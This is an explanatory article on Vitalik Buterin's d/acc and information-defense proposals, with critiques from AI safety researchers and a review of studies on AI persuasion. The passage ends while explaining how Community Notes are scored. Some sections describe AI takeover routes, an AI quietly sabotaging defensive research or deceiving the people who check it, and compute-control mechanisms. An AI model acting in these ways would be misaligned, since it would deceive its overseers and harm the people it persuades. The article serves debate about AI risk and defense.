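# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and information defense: tools against AI-driven manipulation

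## Buterin's case for defensive technology and information defense

d/acc is a program for steering technological progress that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in November 2023. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, the view that technological progress, AI included, should go as fast as possible. Buterin keeps the acceleration and adds a "d", which stands variously for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. On this view society should speed up the technologies that protect people, and should prefer the ones that do so without handing power to a central authority. One branch of the program, info-defense, deals with protection from deception. It matters more to the program as AI improves, because Buterin counts persuasion among the ways an AI could take over.

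Buterin was nineteen when he published the paper behind Ethereum, a blockchain, in late 2013. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Bitcoin had used one for money. According to the publisher's text for Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum aimed to extend the technology to apps, organizations and society at large, with users sharing the power that governments and companies had held. Buterin has since written widely on technology and governance, and the podcast 80,000 Hours interviewed him about d/acc mainly as an essayist.

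### Direction as well as speed

d/acc first appeared in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A month earlier Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. The e/acc movement was gaining followers at the same time. Then, in November, the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave almost no reasons, and retreated after employees threatened to quit en masse.

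Buterin agrees with Andreessen in much of the essay. He points to a century of rising life expectancy, a gain that far outweighed even the dips during the world wars, and concludes that delaying progress by a decade would do enormous harm. He also shares the e/acc complaint that American drug regulators are too slow. He disagrees with Andreessen, however, that progress corrects itself. New technology often fixes the problems caused by the old, but in his examples people had to decide to make that happen. The ozone layer began to recover after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding. He argues that the profit motive alone will not move technology in the right directions.

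Buterin worries that AI could kill everyone, a hypothesis he calls speculative but worth taking seriously, and that it could remove an old limit on tyranny. Emperors depended on distant officials and could not watch everyone, so some practical freedom survived beyond their reach. He observes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that the same kind of automation would let a very small elite run a country.

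This is why he distrusts safety plans that rely on a few good people. He saw the OpenAI board as a failed plan of this kind, in which five people held great power and acted on secret information. He also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see a single organization get advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The organization was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Most respondents presumably already followed him, so the results are weak evidence about the public at large, but they do suggest that his dislike of monopoly is common among people interested in technology.

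Buterin's alternative starts from the balance between attack and defense. He argues that freer forms of government can survive where defense is easy. He credits Switzerland's mountains with much of its ability to devolve power to its cantons and settle major questions by referendum despite having stronger neighbors. His second example is Zomia, the highland region of Southeast Asia whose stateless societies the anthropologist James C. Scott described. He contrasts both places with the open Eurasian steppe.

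These examples illustrate Buterin's claim but don't test it, since he does not consider mountainous places that have had bad governments. Castles are also an awkward case, because they were a very effective defensive technology and kept feudal lords in power. Buterin addressed this in a follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he asked for defense on the Swiss and Zomian model, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism." He therefore cares about who controls the defenses as well as how easy defense is, which is why the program includes "decentralized."

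A more practical version of the argument, and probably the stronger one, is that good defenses reduce the need for coercion. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers; if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to police superspreaders; if readers can sort truth from falsehood themselves, there is less reason to fight over censorship. Buterin had seen how badly groups handle punishment while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donors steer money to public projects. When some users objected that Twitter influencers were among the top earners, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it much harder to respond to bad things than to good ones, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.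 A defensive tool avoids some of this difficulty because it can protect people who have never agreed on whom to punish.

### Four domains, and a test for telling two of them apart

Buterin traces the idea of choosing technologies this way to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists call it differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin admits that the sorting is imperfect. For instance, nuclear weapons favor attack, while nuclear power favors neither side.

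He first divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms covers large-scale physical defense and biological defense. In large-scale defense, he cares more about resilient infrastructure than missile shields, because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. In biological defense, he wants clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and open-source vaccines. He has backed such work through Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall.

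Buterin divides defense in the world of bits by asking "how hard is it to agree, in principle, who the attacker is?" Cyber defense protects against attacks where reasonable people agree on the culprit, such as breaking into a digital wallet or flooding a website with junk traffic until it fails. Info-defense deals with cases where reasonable people may disagree about who is deceiving whom, such as a contested claim about a war or a vaccine.

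That difference explains why Buterin thinks info-defense has to be collective. A program can't check a rumor, or decide whether an investment is a Ponzi scheme, without relying at some point on what a large and knowledgeable group of people believe. The design problem is how to use the group's judgment without letting whoever runs the tool decide the answer. His two favorite solutions are Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price can be read as a probability. He also described several less well-known tools.

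Buterin wants cryptocurrency wallets to explain what a user is about to sign and to flag likely fraud, because people lose money by approving transactions they do not understand. MetaMask, a popular wallet, already kept a database of scam sites and blocked users from visiting them. He considers what counts as a scam more subjective than what counts as a hack, but less subjective than the truth about a political controversy. He argues that such protection should be built into wallets and even browsers so that people do not have to install it themselves.

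pol.is does something different. It is a discussion tool in which participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software looks for groups of like-minded voters and then for statements that win support across the groups. A community facing a contested decision can use it to find out where its factions already agree. Buterin had Ethereum's own disputes in mind. In 2016 and 2017 the community gauged opinion on several of them partly with Carbonvote, a poll that weighted votes by how much of the currency each voter held, and a few rich holders dominated the result. He wanted to see better instruments for measuring what a community thinks, drawing on several signals of membership at once.

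Any such measurement is worthless if one person can pose as a thousand people. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing anything else, can help defend against fake accounts. Buterin gives the example of a digital passport containing data signed by the issuing state. The holder's device can prove that it has a valid signature from that state, so a website can confirm that the visitor is a unique citizen of the country without finding out which one. To enforce uniqueness, the device can also derive a code from the passport and the website's name. A second registration with the same passport would produce the same code, and the site would reject it. Thousands of people at one Ethereum conference had already used related proofs for event tickets through an application called Zupass. Residents of Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro, could also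 vote anonymously through a system built on Zupass.

Buterin classifies these proofs as cyber defense, though they clearly matter for manipulation as well. They show that an account belongs to a distinct person, which would make a bot army expensive. That person could still be dishonest or have rented the account out, and the system relies on states not issuing false passports.

Buterin concedes that he could fairly be accused of "shoehorning" when he describes some of this as defense. Defense means protecting well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones, whereas pol.is mostly helps well-meaning people reach agreement. He suggests that "democracy acceleration" would be a better label for such tools.

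### The 2025 revision

Buterin addressed the shoehorning problem in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He added a second dimension to his chart of technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the two ends depend on closely related science. Similar ideas lie behind Community Notes, a tool for hostile environments, and pol.is, a tool for fairly cooperative ones. Prediction markets are useful in either setting. Solar panels and batteries drive economic growth and also keep a town running when the grid fails. A tool for building consensus therefore no longer has to be presented as a defense against liars to be included in d/acc.

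The essay opens with a story set in 2042 that shows how the parts might work together. A new virus appears, and prediction markets put a 60% chance on at least 10,000 cases. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that detects it. A personal AI running on its owner's device recommends only the safest restaurants and venues. About 60% of people follow simple precautions, which together with air filters end the outbreak within two months. Information tools replace a government order in this story, because people act when they can see the danger coming.

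Buterin also explained why he wants all the parts of d/acc together, by describing what happens when people drop one.

Without its defensive part, d/acc would be a decentralized e/acc. This might prevent any one faction from establishing a dictatorship, but where attack is easy, it would leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. It would also do nothing to stop AIs from disempowering humanity as a whole.

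Buterin argues that without decentralization, the central authority may itself turn out to be the danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. He notes that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization was slow to accept airborne transmission, and that mandates caused a lasting political backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, as he acknowledges by saying "may", but his argument doesn't depend on it. The slow recognition of airborne spread is enough to show that a central authority can get an important fact wrong for everybody at once.

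Buterin argues that if society drops acceleration, it gives up the benefits of growth and encourages cheating, since whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but he does not expect it to work forever.

The criticism he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that d/acc would be fine with half a century to spare, but that superintelligence might be a few years away. He responded partly with proposals for legal liability and an emergency brake on computing power, and he presented both as ways to buy time for defenses. Buterin then asked how an AI would actually take over the world, and matched each route with a branch of d/acc:

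| Route to takeover | Defense |
|---|---|
| It hacks our computers | Cyber defense |
| It creates a super-plague | Biological defense |
| It persuades us to trust it, or to distrust each other | Info-defense |

Info-defense has a different purpose in the last row. In 2023 the typical case was people disagreeing about what is true. Now there is a single adversary, possibly much smarter than its targets, that may win just by turning them against each other.

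### Super-persuasion

Buterin developed this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though humanity cures cancer and aging by 2029 in the same scenario.

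Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality might cut transmission of the diseases by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he says is enough to stop even measles from spreading. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when combined with the others. But Buterin is only trying to show that defenses could create a substantial chance of an attack partly failing, which might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

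All of this assumes that people will build the defenses. An AI that controlled what people read could persuade them that there was no threat and that anyone preparing for one was a criminal, so they would never install the air filters. Buterin has two remedies for super-persuasion, the supposed ability of a very capable AI to convince people far better than any human could.

Buterin wants a less monolithic information ecosystem. The internet has been breaking up since Twitter's heyday, and he welcomes this, though the process is chaotic. He does not explain how fragmentation helps, but presumably a persuader has to win over separate communities with separate sources one at a time, rather than influencing everybody through a single platform. This is in some tension with his enthusiasm for Community Notes, which depends on people who disagree rating the same notes in the same place, because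 a fragmented internet has fewer such places.

The other remedy is an AI that runs on the user's own device and is explicitly loyal to the user. Buterin cites an existing example, Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone itself. His illustrations show it checking web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He thinks protection from scams is a natural market for developing the idea further. He imagines that a person facing a "Wildly Superintelligent" persuader would have help from an analyzer that is only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

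This defense depends on the helper being only slightly weaker than the persuader, since a far weaker one might itself be fooled. Buterin accepts that defense is therefore unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. For this reason, he wants AI capabilities to spread and opposes having one well-meaning laboratory win the race. He stops short of saying that advancing the frontier is good as long as the work is open source.

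He doubts that everyone could have such an assistant in time. His fallback is to start with the people who make the important decisions: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. This might be enough if everything important happens within one election cycle, as the scenario implies. It is also the least democratic part of the program, since for a while it would give the best protection against manipulation to people who already hold power. Buterin offers it only for short timelines, and says his arguments are more compelling if there is more time.

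### Restatements in 2026

By 2026 Buterin was trying to build the local assistant for himself, and in April he described his setup in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). AI had just moved from chatbots to agents, which work at a task for a long time and use many tools. This gives an agent more opportunity than a chatbot to help or harm its owner. Buterin warned readers not to copy his setup and assume it was secure, and called it a starting point for a field that "desperately needs to exist". The same year, the essayist Gwern proposed something similar in *Guardian Angels*, a language model personalized so closely that it emulates its user's values and preferences, partly as protection against increasingly powerful models run by others.

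In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom to act. Their conversation, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, appeared on the website of Andreessen's venture capital firm.

Buterin restated this case most sharply on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to Scott Alexander, a writer he has admired since his teens. Alexander had defended what he calls "Plan C", in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others, pause just before reaching dangerous superintelligence, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin draws on Alexander's own older distinction between asymmetric and symmetric weapons. Logical debate is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence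 and rhetoric are symmetric because they work equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing to build the most powerful AI because one trusts oneself with it is a symmetric weapon, and that the companies' rivals can use the same justification.

The distinction also applies fairly well to info-defense. Super-persuasion is the most extreme form of rhetoric, and whoever has the strongest model can use it, while a good tool for checking claims should help honest speakers more than dishonest ones.

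The essay also offers practical alternatives. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin again called for spreading defensive AI tools so that no organization holds a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), so that no single organization could easily control the model. He expressed sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their weights for anyone to download. His reason, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), is that public weights reduce the lead of closed laboratories and make defensive tools more widely available. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" in these views, and that anyone more confident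 about where AI is going is "totally crazy."

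## Objections from accelerationists and AI safety advocates

In his 2023 essay, Buterin told developers to keep building but also took the risk of extinction seriously, so accelerationists and AI safety advocates, who rarely agree, could both find things to like in it. He wrote a year later that the responses had been largely positive. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who writes about the risks of technology, was typical of the friendly critics. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) called the essay a terrific vision and liked that it managed tensions instead of pushing one principle to its limit, but he also listed several reasons for not embracing d/acc yet.

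### Can anyone steer progress?

The best-known spokesman for e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who runs the computing company Extropic. He posted as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his name in 2023. In March 2026 he and Buterin argued for over 90 minutes in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The hosts framed the disagreement as whether people can steer acceleration.

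Verdon's argument on that question starts from thermodynamics, which took up an early part of the debate. According to e/acc's founding posts of 2022, living things capture energy to maintain and copy themselves, and civilizations do the same on a larger scale. Those that capture more energy outgrow the others. On this view, growth is closer to a law of nature than to a policy, and a country that tries to hold it back mostly makes itself less competitive.

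Buterin partly agrees. According to a summary of the debate by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) would be safer in eight years than in four, but questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. He is more confident that people can steer the direction of technology, and cites the ozone layer and solar panels as examples. Nielsen adds asbestos and the pesticide DDT, and observes that people have often given up dangerous technologies even when enormously profitable industries depended on them. The thermodynamic argument doesn't really address these cases. Even if civilizations that use more energy tend to win, there are many ways to use more energy, and physics doesn't determine which one a civilization adopts.

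A harder problem for Buterin is who decides what counts as defensive. An accelerationist can object that anyone with the authority to sort technologies into good and bad has the kind of power d/acc is supposed to prevent. Verdon would rather leave the sorting to competition. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, a cryptocurrency press article on the debate, he believes that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or technical constraints can concentrate it.

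Most of d/acc survives this objection, because it lets builders and donors choose their own projects and gives nobody a veto. Buterin also has good reason to doubt that competition will be enough. Coinlive reports that his worst fear is AI that makes authoritarian control permanent. If one company or state builds such AI first, later competition may never happen.

The same article identifies the scarcity of AI chips as a problem for both men. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Blockchain voting doesn't change that, and where votes depend on holdings, an AI company could buy them. Scarce chips also limit Verdon's competition to the few firms that can afford to enter. The article cites the internet as a precedent, since it also spread power for a while before a handful of platforms concentrated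 it again.

Another objection is that delaying AI does harm. Andreessen's manifesto describes deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, as a form of murder. Buterin accepts that delay does harm, but in the debate he said that a delay of four years would be worth it, while four hundred would be unacceptable.

This disagreement depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, a four-year delay would lead to about 240 million deaths, or about 3% of the people alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than three percentage points. The assumption that AGI would immediately end all death strongly favors the accelerationists, and a realistic threshold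 would be much lower. People who think the risk is negligible, or that the four years would be wasted, will still oppose the delay.

On how to use the years, Buterin argued that technologies that take account of people's individual circumstances do not speed up just because somebody adds computing power. He complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in which some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless. Verdon's side also replies that a pause lets less scrupulous developers pull ahead. Buterin had made much the same point in 2025, but the objection applies only to a pause that some developers can escape, and he had already tried to design one that nobody could.

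### Is there time to build defenses?

Buterin designed the proposal for AI safety advocates who thought d/acc was too slow. They expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years later, so they wanted to slow dangerous AI work as well as speed up defensive technology. Buterin conceded that his 2023 essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

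Buterin is wary of ordinary regulation because it is designed around the technology of the day. California's SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, applied to those costing over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a top-quality model for a reported $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

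Buterin begins with legal liability, which lets victims sue and doesn't require lawmakers to predict how the harm will happen. He would put it first on users, because they decide what an AI does. A business that may have to pay for harm its AI causes will want a tool it can control, and developers will have to offer such tools. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, so he would also accept liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, in proportion to how much control they have.

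Buterin's most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be partly liable for the damage. Anyone who owns equipment worth hijacking would then have a reason to secure it, without a regulator telling them how. He mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a similar incentive for info-defense.

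Liability works well for moderate harms, where a court can hear the case and the defendant can pay damages. It is much weaker against extinction, because no one would survive to bring a case. Manipulation is also difficult to address through liability, because a victim who has been thoroughly persuaded does not know they have a complaint.

If liability turned out not to be enough, Buterin would go for what he calls a soft pause, an emergency power to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A simple version would require owners to register industrial AI hardware and allow inspectors to verify its location. The more elaborate version works as follows:

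1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, leaving consumer devices alone.
2. Each week, three major international bodies issue digital signatures. At least one of the bodies must have no military affiliation.
3. The chip looks for all three signatures, and the hardware stops running if any is missing.

The signatures are the same for every machine, so the three bodies cannot keep one army's data center running without keeping all the others running too. The chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had been published on a blockchain, which would presumably stop the signers from secretly giving them to a favored customer.

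Requiring all three signatures also helps guard against persuasion, an advantage Buterin does not mention. Any one of the three bodies can halt the hardware by refusing to sign, so an AI would have to fool all of them every week to keep running.

But the design lets any one of them stop the world's AI industry for bad reasons, and a government could pressure one into doing so. They could not use this power to favor a particular company, which is probably why Buterin tolerates it, but it is still a lot of central power for a program based on distrust of it. Chips already in use would also lack the lock, and replacing enough of them could take up much of a five-year timeline.

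Buterin estimates that a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, so neither measure can work for long. Delay also helps only if defenses can be built in the meantime.

### Technologies that may have no defense

Nielsen doubts that they always do. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. The only protection against them is ignorance. He connects this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a vulnerable world, in which some discovery would almost certainly bring disaster unless society changed drastically.

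Nielsen starts from the same history as Buterin. People noticed acid rain and the ozone hole and responded, and they responded more strongly when the threat was worse. He calls this a governance feedback loop and reads d/acc as an attempt to strengthen it. But the loop works only if people have time to respond between the first harm and the last. If one person could cause a catastrophe with cheap materials, the first warning might be the catastrophe itself. d/acc therefore seems sensible to him in a friendly world. In a vulnerable world, he sees it as a good start that does not address how to avoid discovering recipes for such a catastrophe.

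Buterin discussed the vulnerable world hypothesis in his response to *AI 2027*, where he said he would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down every wolf. The usual proposal for protecting a vulnerable world is a single power that watches everybody. He argues that this cannot work where no such power exists, and that a capable AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. These are good reasons to distrust such surveillance, but they don't show that the world is unlikely to be vulnerable.

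Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed with Buterin on this point when he reposted the essay with comments on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that armor is better when there is a choice, but argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody can armor everyone all the time. He would decide case by case, and he thinks superintelligence is a case where armor is not enough and the most powerful systems themselves have to be trustworthy.

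Nielsen also thinks that sorting technologies into defensive and offensive will be very tricky. Many nuclear states have described their weapons as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine a weapon. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but even that is difficult with information. People who spread conspiracy theories often sincerely believe they are helping, and "today's misinformation can be tomorrow's conventional wisdom." An assistant that filtered out everything false by current standards would also filter out some claims that later turn out to be true.

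Nielsen's third objection is that markets underpay for safety because most of the benefit goes to people who never bought it. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He wanted to know exactly how Buterin would change the market.

Buterin's fullest answer is a scheme called deep funding. People are bad at judging large questions of value. In one famous study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors therefore answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all the remaining comparisons, and the organizers use the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This could divide money quite fairly among defensive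 projects, but it does not raise the money, which was most of what Nielsen was asking about.

Nielsen also notes that he can modify his open-source browser in principle, but in practice he uses what the programmers give him. A very capable AI might rewrite the browser on request, but he suspects that few people have the skill to specify what they want. Most people would therefore have to trust that an open assistant is loyal.

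### Who would build a loyal assistant?

Kokotajlo's more basic worry is that there may be no loyal AI to distribute. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario's leading American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has aligned its systems (made them reliably pursue what their makers intend). Its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and failed in the same way. Some academics might work out how to build a trustworthy human-level system in 2028, but by then it is too late, and the leading AI may well be sabotaging them through regulation and distractions.

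This undermines even Buterin's fallback of protecting decision-makers first. They would need an analyzer nearly as capable as the persuader, and the only ones available would come from the persuader's own maker or from a foreign rival that American leaders would be right not to trust. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an aligned system, and he expects the extra work of alignment to take more than three months.

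How much a short lead matters depends on how AI capabilities grow. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same. If one laboratory starts at 100 and another at 90, and both double every year, they reach 800 and 720 after three years, and the follower still has nine-tenths of the leader's capability. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, because whoever discovers it could then find all the other leaps first. Buterin's example of a slightly weaker analyzer fits exponential growth, while Kokotajlo's scenario fits either faster growth or a sudden leap.

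Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, wrote that Buterin had misjudged who would build the defenses. In the scenario, the best AIs belong to one coalition, and these AIs would also design the defensive technology. If a good air filter or lie detector stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, since their AIs would all be trained on similar data with similar methods and could have the same faults.

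Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, partly defended Buterin, arguing that sabotage by omission is risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts kept finding good ideas the AI had missed, that would be evidence against it, and the company could train the behavior away. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms that would stop OpenAI from accumulating unaccountable power, and that OpenAI would turn out not to be doing most of them, yet no consensus forms that this proves bad intent. Similarly, he argued, an AI could fund plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that mattered. He conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defenses.

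That concession seems important because the argument then depends less on whether an AI could hold back than on whether its owners would be suspicious enough to check. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to put in the effort.

He also argued in Buterin's favor that being six months behind may not be fatal, because attackers and defenders both need years to roll out physical infrastructure. He added that it isn't obvious that several misaligned AIs would side with each other against humanity. One could inform on the rest in return for a reward, and people with working courts can make more believable promises than a machine that is planning to break the law. Lukas Finnveden replied that people probably would not offer enough, and that past some level of capability they could not tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. A loyal assistant would help with that, but getting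 one is the original problem.

Despite these objections, Kokotajlo agreed with several points in the essay. He thinks longer timelines would leave more room for defense, shares Buterin's worry about hostility to open-source AI, and does not want one dominant AI to be the only plan. He invited Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, with a page on what people should start building now and a few more on how it would stop the takeover. He predicted that the trouble would come when somebody had to build the analyzers.

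Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, questioned the general hope that defensive AI will keep pace with harmful AI, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. By 2025 there were reports of people developing delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He argued that societies seldom prepare even after a disaster, let alone before one, and gave as an example their failure to shut down risky virus research after Covid.

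### Experiments on persuasion and protection

Something close to the AI that Yudkowsky asked for existed, at least in a laboratory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued with each of them over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. In follow-up work, the same researchers found that the effect came mostly from facts and evidence, and largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade without them. But conspiracy belief is not psychosis, and the participants had agreed to the conversation. No one had turned the experiment into a product that reached people in trouble, which was much of Yudkowsky's point.

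*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) is the largest study of the kind of AI persuasion that d/acc's information defenses would have to counter. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues in total. Conversations that combined the most effective techniques moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who were initially opposed. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

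Those shifts are large for political persuasion, though far from mind control. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51% and better prompting by as much as 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

These results both support and weaken Buterin's case. An assistant that checks claims should work well against a persuader that relies on making many checkable claims, many of them wrong. But small developers can also use persuasion training, so the threat could arise before superintelligence. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is poor evidence of what a much stronger system could do over months as someone's trusted companion.

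Costello and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing attack and defense together in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. They had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. With its safety training removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, by roughly a dozen points in each case. The ordinary version was almost as effective at promoting the theories. In the terms Buterin borrowed from Scott Alexander, this kind of AI conversation looks like a symmetric weapon.

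Two other findings favor the defender. The model became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation reversed the beliefs it had created. But the correcting model was as strong as the one that had created those beliefs, and the researchers delivered the correction themselves. Buterin's analyzer would have to work while a stronger persuader was still talking to the user, and the user would have to keep listening to the analyzer.

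Experiments with AI as an everyday fact-checker are less encouraging. In *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to 2,159 Americans and gave some of them ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not, on average, make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly marked them as false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but people will presumably still follow a checker when it is wrong, including one that somebody has corrupted.

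A small study suggests that relying on a checker may also weaken people's own ability to spot misinformation over time. Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Discussing the items with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they had its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by about 15%. With so few participants, the size of that drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, relying on a good assistant would leave users more exposed to manipulation when it fails or is turned against them.

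## Community Notes: can a crowd agree on what is misleading?

Community Notes on X shows a volunteer's correction to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so it does not depend on a single AI checker being right. The system began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it.

To join Community Notes, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). New contributors can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by rating reliably. A note is usually a sentence or two explaining why a post may be misleading, with links to sources. Other contributors see it under the post and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until enough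 of them agree, its status is "needs more ratings" and ordinary users cannot see it. X generally locks a note's status after two weeks.

### How the algorithm scores a note

If X simply counted approvals, the larger political camp would win every dispute. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a ranking rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers at Stanford and X, set out the core of it. The model counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

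predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm estimates all the values together from the ratings alone, including each rater's position, by choosing those that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. A penalty on large values prevents a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. For a single note, this amounts to plotting each rater's rating against their position and drawing the line that fits best. The slope of the line is f_n. Its height at the center of the position axis, after subtracting the overall mean and the raters' leniency,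 is i_n, which alone serves as the note's score.

As a simplified example, suppose that 80 of 100 raters have f = −1 and 20 have f = +1, μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and large values are not penalized.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 raters at −1 | 90% | 65% |
| Approval among the 20 raters at +1 | 10% | 65% |
| Raw approval | 74% | 65% |
| Note's position, f_n | −0.40 | 0 |
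| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Shown, with a threshold of 0.40? | No | Yes |

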